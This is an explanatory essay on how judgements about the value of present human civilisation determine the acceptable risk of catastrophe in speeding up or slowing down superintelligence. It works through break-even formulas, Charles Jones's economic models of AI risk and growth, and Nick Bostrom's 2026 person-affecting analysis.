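# How judgements about the value of human civilisation shape views on speeding up or slowing down AI

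## How a judgement about the present enters the choice of speed

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about how fast they should go. Accelerating AI means acting to make very capable systems arrive, or go into use, sooner than they otherwise would, while slowing it means acting to make them arrive later, through a gentler pace, a pause or a halt. Most of the public argument is about how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. People argue less about how good the world would be if nobody built such systems, and how much of it is worth risking for a better one.

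An estimate of AI's danger does not by itself determine which speed someone favours. In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds large AI models, put the risk of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 20%. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) reports that he nevertheless considers a halt neither practical nor desirable, and thinks abundance for everyone is more likely. Two months later Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He concluded, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), that "We should obviously be cautious."

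Musk also says that he sees no way to stop the momentum of AI, so the two men may differ about what is feasible as well as about what is worth having. An exchange on the forum LessWrong isolates the difference in values more clearly. In *Winning the power to lose*, KatjaGrace (2025) argued that the stakes put most people on the same side, since everybody gains from a great future and from not being dead. Adam Kaufman replied that people who understand the risk can still act differently because they want different things. Some, he said, would happily accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of superintelligence that does what humans want, while others would refuse a 10% chance of extinction even for a 90% chance of utopia.

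### The break-even risk

A little algebra shows what separates Kaufman's two groups. Write S for the value of the world going on without advanced AI, G for the value of the outcome if AI goes well, C for the value of catastrophe, and p for the probability that going ahead ends in catastrophe. Going ahead yields G with probability 1 − p and C with probability p, so its expected value is

(1 − p)G + pC = G − p(G − C).

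Staying put yields S. Going ahead is better when G − p(G − C) is larger than S, and so long as G is better than C this rearranges to

p < (G − S)/(G − C).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is worth it on a given set of values. The numerator is the difference in value between success and the present, and the denominator is the difference in value between success and catastrophe. The better the present is relative to those two outcomes, the less risk is worth taking.

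Multiplying all three values by ten, or adding a thousand to each, doesn't change the answer, so success can be set at 100 and catastrophe at 0. The last column of the table below sets catastrophe at −100 instead, for someone who fears an outcome much worse than nothing at all.

| Value of the present (S) | Break-even risk if C = 0 | Break-even risk if C = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 50% | 25% |
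| 10 | 90% | 45% |
| −10 | every risk acceptable | 55% |

Kaufman's gamblers must value the present below 50, and his refusers must value it above 90. In the bottom row, the fraction comes to 110% when C is 0. Someone who thinks the present is worse than nothing would prefer even the catastrophe, so no probability of catastrophe can count against going ahead. This conclusion depends on the catastrophe being no worse than nothing. If it would be worse than the present, even someone with a very dark view of the world has a limit on the probability of catastrophe they would accept.

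Health economists have long used the same equation in reverse, to infer how much a person values a state of health from the risk of death they would accept to escape it. In the "standard gamble", they ask a person to imagine living permanently in some state of ill health, then offer a treatment that either restores full health or kills at once. The person states the highest risk of death they would accept. In *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals*, Flood, Barlow and colleagues (2018) explain that indifference at a 10% risk of death gives the state a value of 0.9, and indifference at 90% gives it a value of 0.1. A questionnaire for people with multiple sclerosis, described in *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index*, also allowed for states worse than death, by letting respondents say they would take the treatment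 even with a 100% chance of failure.

The medical work also gives a reason to be careful when inferring people's values from their choices. In the survey by Flood and colleagues, completed by 119 people, the gamble consistently produced higher scores for the same health states than a plain rating scale did. One plausible reason is that people dislike gambling with death more than their ratings would suggest. Someone who refuses a 10% risk of extinction may therefore rate the present at only 70 and refuse because they dislike the gamble itself.

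A person can love life as it is and still give it a low S, because S measures the present against what success would bring. Suppose someone scores the present at 80, on a scale where the best life anyone has known scores 100. If success would be worth 100, the break-even risk is 20%. If success would be worth 1,000, it is 92%, even though the person's opinion of the present is the same. The break-even risk therefore depends heavily on whether more wealth and more years keep adding value at a fairly steady rate, and so do the results of the economist Charles Jones's model. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), another economic model, the tolerable risk rises with the growth that AI brings, yet on one choice of parameters a benevolent planner would accept a risk of no more than about 0.0028%.

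### When, as well as whether

The break-even risk compares going ahead with never going ahead. Most real proposals concern timing, and there the sum is different. Another year's wait gives safety research time to lower p, and each point by which p falls is worth one hundredth of the distance between G and C. Against that stands the good that people would have had in the year if AI had already arrived and gone well. To a first approximation, then, waiting pays as long as

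(fall in p over the year) × (G − C) > good forgone in that year.

If a year of research would lower p from 20% to 18%, and G − C is 100, waiting that year gains 2 units. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay itself loses less than that.

A high break-even risk is therefore not enough to justify haste. People who infer "go now" from "the gamble is worth taking" haven't compared going now with waiting. If someone puts the present at 10 and believes p is 50%, going ahead is much better than never going ahead, since the break-even risk is 90%. But if waiting one more year would cut p to 40%, the wait would gain 10 units. Launching at once would be better only if the delay also lost more than 10 units, which is the present world's entire value on that scale.

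The value of the present affects the timing rule by determining how much people lose in a year of delay. If ordinary life is nearly as good as life after a success, those who live through the extra year lose very little, but those who die during it miss the success altogether. Logan Riggs, in the discussion under the essay by KatjaGrace, based a rule of thumb on this. About 1% of the world's people die each year, so a year's delay is worth it only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by at least one percentage point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counts 170,000 deaths a day. That makes 62 million a year, or about three quarters of one per cent of some eight billion people, so Riggs's 1% slightly overstates the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay.

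### Three ways to rate the present highly, and three to rate it low

People who want to protect the world as it is have different reasons, and those reasons do not all affect the same term of the formula.

The simplest judgement about the present is that life is good. Most people would rather go on living than not, and they have friends, work and music. This puts S high on the scale, with the effect shown in the table.

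Another reason is that valuable things that already exist have a claim to be kept, even if something better could replace them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of conservatism, and Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some philosophers extend it to humanity itself. This belief affects both G and S. Someone who looks only at how well lives go may count a future in which radically altered descendants flourish as a success, while someone who wanted today's people and ways of life to continue may count it as a loss. The belief therefore narrows the gap between G and S, which lowers the break-even risk.

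Finally, the present may matter for what could come of it. If a vast number of good lives could follow, a catastrophe now would destroy far more than the lives of the eight billion people it killed. Today's world would then deserve careful protection even if it were fairly miserable. But this view supports delaying superintelligence much better than it supports renouncing it. If civilisation could reach a future with those lives without superintelligence, or build superintelligence safely two centuries from now, S is close to G and there is little to gain by taking the risk now. If superintelligence is the only way to get there, a permanent ban forfeits that future too, and S is low.

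A low rating of the present has equally mixed implications for speed. Many people are poor or ill, and a technology that cures disease and multiplies wealth would help them most, so someone who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off will see more harm in each year of delay. But S is the value of the world continuing without superintelligence, and that world may keep reducing poverty and finding medicines. Someone who assumes that today's misery would otherwise be permanent sets S too low.

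Another reason to rate the present low is that everyone dies, including the rich and healthy. For this reason, Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. It would be odd to call this a low opinion of human life, because death is a great loss only if living is good. The belief that living is good therefore leads one person to protect the present and another to call it intolerable. They disagree about whether to protect a civilisation that outlives its members or the members themselves.

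The remaining view really is a low opinion of civilisation, since it holds that civilisation causes more suffering than good. Mogensen cites David Benatar, who holds that it would be better if there were no more conscious life at all, and Todd May, who thinks the torment people inflict on animals is a reason to take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. Such a view can make S negative, but it need not favour acceleration, because a successful superintelligence might expand the same civilisation, including its animal farming, to a much larger scale. G would then be negative too and could fall below C, in which case the derivation of the break-even risk no longer holds.

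### Whose lives count

Several of these valuations rest on a disagreement about whose good counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only in how it affects people who already exist or who will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the good in the lives of people whose existence depends on our choices.

The difference is clearest in C. For existing people, extinction means losing the years they had left, which Bostrom rounds to 40 on average. That loss is terrible but bounded. As Mogensen observes, billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and too early. Extinction also means that nobody survives them, which on the impersonal view can matter far more than everything else.

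Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, meaning the yearly chance of losing what one values to something other than AI. Suppose the risk from launching, p, starts at 20% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. Someone with impersonal values might care only whether civilisation survives, and might put the yearly chance of some other disaster destroying it at 0.1%. They would wait until p had fallen to about 1%, which takes some thirty years. Someone with person-affecting values faces a hazard of about 1% a year, the rate at which the people who count are dying. They would launch once p reached about 9%, after some eight years. Their preferred dates are more than two decades apart, even though they agree on every fact about AI. The calculation leaves out the good of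 the years spent waiting and holds the death rate constant, so the exact figures should not be relied on.

Michael Dickens objected that Riggs's one-point rule holds only for someone who does not care at all about people not yet born. Riggs agreed that valuing the unborn would drastically lower the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also sets out the impersonal argument that delay is right because it gives researchers and regulators time to reduce existential risk, and even a minor reduction outweighs reaching utopia earlier.

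Bostrom once condensed the impersonal attitude into "Maxipok", the rule of thumb that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes this rule, arguing that many other efforts rival reducing existential risk in expected value, even for someone who gives the far future great weight. If that is right, the single number G leaves out too much, because a year's delay could change how good the eventual success is, and the current timing rule has no term for that.

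### Disagreement about values and disagreement about facts

None of this shows that most disagreements over speed are about values. Knight Lee, replying to Kaufman, thought they are mostly about facts, because people who race ahead despite the danger tend to believe that the future will be worse if a rival country builds superintelligence first. Matthew Barnett, who describes himself as on the accelerationist side, disagreed. He argued that two people could agree on every prediction and still differ on how bad it would be if slowing AI delayed medical technology that would have saved our ageing parents and billions of other people.

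Disputes about the speed of AI can come from different values or different beliefs about the facts. We can tell which explains a given dispute by asking what dates the two parties would choose if they agreed on p and on how fast it falls with time. If they would still choose different dates, they disagree about values; otherwise, their dispute was about facts.

People who share the worry disagree about the size of p. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports Hinton's 10% alongside the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that everyone dies if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. At Yudkowsky's end of the range, values hardly affect the choice between going ahead now and never. If p is 99% and catastrophe is scored 0, only someone who scores the present below 1 would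 go ahead, whereas at a p of one in a thousand only someone who scores it above 99.9 would refuse. Between these extremes, where Musk's and Hinton's estimates lie, differences in S decide the choice.

The evidence will not narrow that range soon, for reasons Nielsen (2023) gives in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. A fully convincing account of how AI could destroy humanity would itself be dangerous to publish. A strong enough warning would lead people to prevent the disaster it described. And any path to disaster that a human can describe in detail does not need superhuman intelligence. He suspects that, lacking good evidence, many people choose their position by tribe and self-interest. If so, their values influence their estimates of p. Without noticing, someone who longs for the cure may judge the danger small, and someone content with the world may judge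 it large. Nielsen also objects to the idea of a "probability of doom", because the outcome depends on choices still to come. Unlike the bare break-even formula, the timing rule partly answers this objection, since it lets p change with what people do in the meantime.

Whether delay lowers the risk at all is a separate factual question. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reasons that delay gives more time to work on making AI safe but leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, that a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce. Delay tends to lower total risk when the risk from AI is large compared with the other risks combined, and to raise it when AI risk is comparatively small. McAleese adds that a pause could make AI riskier by creating a "hardware overhang", in which computing power might build up and allow a sudden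 jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival could therefore favour speeding up or slowing down, depending on these estimates.

### What the formula leaves out

A patient who takes the standard gamble bears the result of her own decision, whereas a few companies and governments make decisions about AI whose results everyone bears. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers who know that longer safety research makes a safe system more likely, but who also want to be first to a valuable prize. For such a developer, G includes a reward that nobody else collects, and S is probably a world in which a competitor has won rather than the world as it is. Both changes raise the developer's break-even risk above everyone else's. A new safety technique could then do harm if it lowers p enough for a company to launch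 but not enough for the public to accept the risk.

Some people who would bear the risks of AI have objected. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom writes that he is 58 and that his chance of reaching 65 depends heavily on decisions by the head of an AI company. He calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A favourable expected value does not answer either complaint, because someone may think the gamble a good one and still deny that a private firm has any right to take it on behalf of people who never agreed.

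The derivation also requires a single scale for S, G and C that applies to everyone. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard even for ordinary surveys of well-being. A step from 6 to 7 on a satisfaction scale may be a bigger gain for one person than for another, and averaging the scores already favours total welfare over priority for the worst off. Judgements about a state also depend on who makes them. In the survey by Flood and colleagues, people who used mental health services gave depression a lower value than the other groups did. A comfortable commentator may likewise misjudge S for the world's poor and sick.

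Ranking options by expected value is itself a choice. It treats a sure 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100 as equally good, and a cautious person can reject that without misunderstanding the numbers. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* examines decision theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes, and finds that arguments for protecting the long-run future that hold under expected value may fail under these theories. If catastrophe is the worst case, giving it extra weight lowers the break-even risk. For someone who fears a miserable future more than an empty one, the same caution may be a reason against human survival.

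## How much risk a richer life is worth: Charles Jones's model

In February 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, gave his own break-even risk in *Should GPT exist?* He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and admitted that his own might be as high as 0.02.

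If a world with all the answers scores 100 and extinction scores 0, Aaronson's Faust parameter of 0.02 implies that the present scores 98. The score is high even though he describes himself as a pessimist about climate change, war and the survival of liberal democracy, and wants to see whether AI can help. The 2% is the most extinction risk he would accept for knowledge alone, and he did not say what he would risk for a cure for cancer.

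The next month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the 2% was the most risk he would accept, not a forecast as some readers had thought. His forecast was also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured proceeding "with extreme caution".

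The blogger Scott Alexander replied that technology is a wonderful bet but that nobody should stake everything on one bet. He imagined a gambler with $1,000 who guesses coin flips correctly 75% of the time and doubles or loses whatever she stakes. If she stakes everything five times running, she ends with about $7,600 on average, but she has a 76% chance of ending with nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing repeated bets, she should stake half her money each time. Alexander argued that society survived its losing bets on leaded petrol and thalidomide, but that betting on a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything.

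Aaronson found his number by introspection, and Alexander's rule does not supply one. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated one with the methods economists use to value safety. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks when people should keep using a technology that makes them richer but might kill them all. Catastrophe in the paper means extinction. *American Economic Review: Insights* published it as *The AI Dilemma* in 2024.

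### When to switch the AI off

Jones's simple model has a population of identical people who can run a powerful AI for as many years as they like. In each year of use, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and everybody dies with probability δ. If people survive until they switch the AI off, they keep the living standard they have reached. To simplify the algebra, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, as soon as people choose how long to run the AI.

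Write u(c) for the worth of a year lived at consumption c, with death scored at 0, and u′(c) for the worth of one more unit of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by g × c units, which are worth g × c × u′(c). It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) gives Jones's rule, which is to keep using the AI as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

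The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because each scales the gain and the loss by the same factor.

The value of v can be estimated from people's choices about safety. The usual American figure for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Jones puts average consumption at around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, and v is about six. A judgement about how good life is now enters his model through v, which is higher when life is already good relative to what a little more money would add to it.

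The answer depends on how quickly v rises as people get richer, which depends on γ, which measures risk aversion. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the worth of a year, while with γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should stop when v reaches 10%/1%, or 10.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
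|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ = 1, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Raising v from 6 to 10 means raising the logarithm by 4, which requires a 55-fold increase in consumption. For comparison, American income per head has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

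If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop using the AI when v reaches 5. It is already 6, so they should never switch the AI on, whichever γ they have. Jones says that he made up both values of δ, and nobody can tell which is nearer the truth. Reasonable doubt about δ alone is therefore enough to move a person with γ = 1 from accepting a one-in-three gamble to refusing any risk from the AI. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) wonders whether the 33% applies to the people building AI, because perhaps entrepreneurs "are not very risk averse".

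### Why the gambler's rule gives a different answer

Kelly's rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, someone who follows the rule must refuse any bet that could leave her with nothing, however large the prize. Jones's γ = 1 case also uses the logarithm, yet it allows a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Jones takes the logarithm only of what living people consume. He scores death separately, at 0, and a year of life at average American consumption at 6. The score for a year of life is 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of that average. It falls to 0 when c is about 1/400, so on this scale death is no worse than living on $100 a year. Extinction lowers the score by six and a 55-fold rise in consumption raises it by four, so a large gamble can be worth taking. The disagreement is about C, the value of catastrophe.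 If C is minus infinity, the break-even risk is zero whatever one thinks of the present.

Minus infinity is hard to defend as a literal value. Alexander granted that the first vaccination carried a minute chance of creating a terrible pathogen, but he did not think people should have refused it. The rule also has strange implications if civilisation could perish without AI, for instance through nuclear war. Every option then carries some chance of total loss, and the best option under the rule is whichever carries the least, which could be building the AI.

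Alexander's point about repetition is stronger. Ten technologies that each have a 50% chance of killing everyone leave a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival, even if each gamble looked attractive when people took it. In Jones's simple model, people eventually stop gambling because they have more to lose and less to gain as they get richer. But with γ = 1, they stop only after taking a one-in-three risk of extinction.

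### The ceiling on what wealth can add

When γ is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c. That is 6 for the average American today, and it would be 7 with unlimited wealth. In the break-even formula, S is 6, G is 7 and C is 0, so the break-even risk for unlimited wealth is one seventh, or about 14%.

Jones's own break-even risk for infinite consumption is half as large, because he allows for growth without AI. In his second model, people either adopt AI permanently, with a single risk of extinction at the start, or never adopt it. If they never adopt it, their consumption still grows by 2% a year, and that growth alone takes them much of the way from 6 to 7. With Jones's discounting, the break-even risk is then 7.1% for infinite consumption and 4.9% for an AI that raises growth to 10%. With γ = 3, the two figures are 2.6% and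 1.9%.

When γ is 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain death is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that many economists work with values above 1. His reaction is reasonable, but it is a judgement about the conclusion, not a measurement of anyone's γ.

The ceiling may also be too low. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a 2024 essay that summarises and extends Jones's work, Tom Houlden reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with infinite wealth today can live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, because people have since invented medicines and many other things that no amount of money could buy then. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 12, and the world without AI stayed the same, the break-even risk for unlimited wealth would rise from 14%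 to 50%.

### Rich and poor

Jones concludes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI than richer people, because extra consumption benefits them more. He gives no worked figures for this. The following arithmetic is not his, but it uses his formula for γ = 2 and his two thresholds.

| Consumption (US average = 1) | Worth of a year (7 − 1/c) | v = 7c − 1 | If δ = 1% (limit 10) | If δ = 2% (limit 5) |
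|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | accept | accept |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | accept | refuse |
| 2 | 6.5 | 13 | refuse | refuse |

The three people in the table agree about how dangerous AI is and how much growth it brings, and they have the same attitude to risk. Only their circumstances differ, which is why one accepts the risk at both levels of danger and another refuses it at both.

The poorer person tolerates more risk than the richer one almost entirely because growth would add more to her life. A 10% rise in consumption adds about 0.2 to the value of a year of her life and only 0.05 to his. The current value of their lives explains very little of the difference, since a year of hers scores 5, not far below his 6.5.

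The formula fails for people much poorer than this. At a seventh of the American average, around $5,700 a year, 7 − 1/c falls to zero, and below that the formula rates life as worse than death. By Jones's comparison, American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries, so the typical life there would be rated worse than death, which is absurd. With γ = 1, this happens only below about $100 a year, but that value also allows the one-in-three gamble. No γ in Jones's table gives both sensible results for the very poor and cautious results for the rich.

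The argument also depends on the poor receiving the growth. Jones assumes that everyone's consumption rises by the same proportion, but the owners of AI companies might keep most of the gains. If consumption grew by only 2% a year for a person at half the American average, the limit at δ = 1% would be 2. Her v is 2.5, so she should refuse as well. Whether poorer people actually welcome AI more than richer people do is a separate, empirical question.

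### Why extra years escape the ceiling

Jones supposes that an AI able to raise growth to 10% a year could also lengthen lives by helping to cure cancer and heart disease. In his second model, he cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and greatly changes the break-even risks.

| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
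|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Even the person with γ = 3, who would accept a risk of less than 2% for wealth, would now accept one of more than 25%. A longer life adds whole years, each worth six or seven units, while more consumption only moves the value of each year closer to the ceiling. In his slides, Jones says that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people do need more time to enjoy what they have. He adds that people lose their lives whether cancer or AI kills them, so only the total risk of death matters. Bostrom's calculation also weighs years of life lost against years gained.

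A rough calculation shows where the figure of about a quarter comes from. Jones discounts future years by 1% annually, and a 1% annual death rate raises the total discount to 2%. At that rate, a constant annual benefit is worth 50 years' benefit today. Halving mortality lowers the discount to 1.5% and raises the value to about 67 years' benefit. Someone who accepts a 25% chance of losing all of this has an expected value of 50, the same as before. Houlden derives the 25% similarly, and higher consumption accounts for the rest of the figure.

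This result assumes that years of life don't have diminishing returns. Jones applies γ only to consumption, so the 150th year counts as much as the 50th, apart from discounting. If the added years were worth only half as much as the present ones, the 25% would fall to about 14%.

Jones also assumes that without AI the death rate stays at 1% for ever, so people can grow richer but never healthier. If ordinary research achieved the same halving of mortality 50 years later, the break-even risk would fall from 25% to about 16%, leaving consumption aside. The large numbers therefore depend on the assumption that only AI can do much about early death, as well as on a high value on life.

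### What changes for someone who cares about the far future

Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, would be expected to refuse such gambles, and Jones's model bears this out as long as AI brings only wealth. When he lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, the break-even risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ = 3. As the weight on the future grows without limit, the break-even risk falls to zero, because an endless future is at stake while the gain is still limited by the ceiling on utility.

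When AI also halves mortality, the result reverses. With the same low discount rate, the break-even risk rises to 91% for both values of γ. Jones holds the birth rate per head constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. After accounting for births, deaths and discounting, welfare falls by 0.55% a year without AI and by 0.05% with it. Total future welfare is therefore eleven times as large with AI, and a ten-elevenths (91%) chance of losing it all would break even.

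To show that a high tolerance for risk does not depend on population growth, Jones offers a variant in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, and a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, would accept a risk of up to 50% in exchange, which is still huge, though far below 91%.

The variant also assumes that people will never have long lives without AI, and the longtermist case for haste in Jones's paper depends on this assumption. If other research would double lifespans a century later than AI would, AI would add only one century of longer lives to an endless future. Someone who does not discount the future would accept almost no risk of extinction for that gain.

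### Extinction and ordinary death

Jones points out that the planner behind all of these figures treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same 10% chance either way. He writes that many people feel the two are different, and accounting for that feeling could lower the break-even risks.

The equivalence holds even in Jones's second model, which includes future generations. With a fixed birth rate, losing a tenth of the people now means losing a tenth of their descendants for ever, which matches the expected loss from a 10% chance of extinction. The two losses differ if the survivors of a disaster would have more children and restore their numbers, because nobody can do that after extinction. They also differ for someone who cares whether humanity's languages, families and unfinished work continue, apart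 from how many people enjoy them.

### Growth without AI, and the value of a pause

In the simple model, the only alternative to AI is no growth at all, and nothing can be done to make AI safer. Jones acknowledges the second limitation and says that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden addressed both limitations.

Jones first let the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and spread the risk over the years of use. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best period of use for someone with γ just above 1 drops from 37 years to 15. The change is smaller when AI brings 30% growth, because growing by 2% a year adds little after that.

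Next he tested a six-month pause before the arrival of an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It raised welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was also low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause added 3.27% to the discounted value of the future, while the losses in the cases where it lowered welfare were around 0.4%.

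Jones's original stopping rule suggests why the people most eager for growth gain most from waiting. At 30% growth and 1% risk, someone with γ = 1 would run the AI for 80 years and someone with γ = 2 for about five. A lower yearly risk is worth far more to the person who would be exposed to it for 80 years. Someone with a high tolerance for risk can therefore also have a strong reason to delay, as we would expect from the timing rule.

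In Houlden's last exercise, people choose how long to pause. If each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by about a tenth, five years bring it from 1% to 0.6%, and 13 years bring it to 0.27%. He originally found that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had settled on locally good answers instead of the best ones. Correcting it revealed more worthwhile pauses, so his original results understate the case for waiting. He also warns that a pause achieves nothing unless people spend it on safety work.

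### What to spend on lowering the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of national income should be spent on making it less dangerous.

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over one or two decades, that could justify spending 5 to 10% of income each year, if the spending were effective.

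The biggest uncertainty is how much safety spending would reduce the risk. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1%, safety work can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With ten years before the danger arrives, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with other values, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

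In the runs where the best amount to spend on safety is zero, the danger is small and safety work is ineffective. If the initial risk were 0.1% and everything else stayed at the baseline, people would do better to spend nothing on safety. Jones does not claim to know the right figure, as Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school.

Jones deliberately makes the calculation selfish, counting only the lives of people now alive. When he adds concern for future people equal in number to the present population, the baseline share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. But the selfish result is more useful in a dispute over speed, because it requires only that people value their own lives highly, not that they be longtermists. It also applies to someone who would accept a 29% risk for a longer life, since she would still prefer a 0.67% risk to a 1% risk.

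The later paper also shows how sensitive the earlier threshold was to the figure used for consumption. It puts American consumption at about $56,000 per person. If a year of life is still worth $250,000, v is roughly 4.5 rather than 6, and a 2% yearly risk no longer rules AI out from the start. People would run it for about five years if γ = 1, and for less than a year if γ = 2.

Jones notes that AI laboratories' decisions affect other people so much that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should respond by taxing the chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

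## The interests of people now alive: Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper

Jones's break-even risks were highest when AI lengthened people's lives as well as making them richer. In February 2026 Bostrom published a working paper that is almost entirely about longer lives. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive if it could stop them from ageing. Catastrophe here means that launching superintelligence kills everyone.

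Bostrom had long warned that AI might destroy humanity, and Haggstrom writes that the paper shocked people who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing such risks. Bostrom still thinks the danger is real, but he now weighs it only against the interests of people who already exist.

### A patient who will die without surgery

Bostrom compares the choice of whether to develop superintelligence to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a daily risk of death that gradually rises. The operation might kill him, but if it succeeded, he would live many more years in better health. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the one critics of the race to superintelligence often make with Russian roulette, in which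 a healthy person risks death for no good reason.

Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in the patient's position, because disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

In an interview for Wired, the journalist Steven Levy objected that a patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind, whereas extinction leaves nobody. Bostrom replied that this had concerned him too, but that the paper was about what would be best for people who exist now, "like you and me and our families and the people in Bangladesh". Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes the interview.

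Bostrom says early in the paper that he takes a person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He also keeps to what he calls mundane considerations, the kind most educated people would recognise, and sets aside "arcane" ones such as aliens, infinite ethics and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He thinks these matter but finds them harder to handle.

### Forty years against 1,400

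Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide, and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at around 0.07% a year, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007).

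If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. This threshold is the break-even risk from the opening section, with S = 40, G = 1,400 and C = 0.

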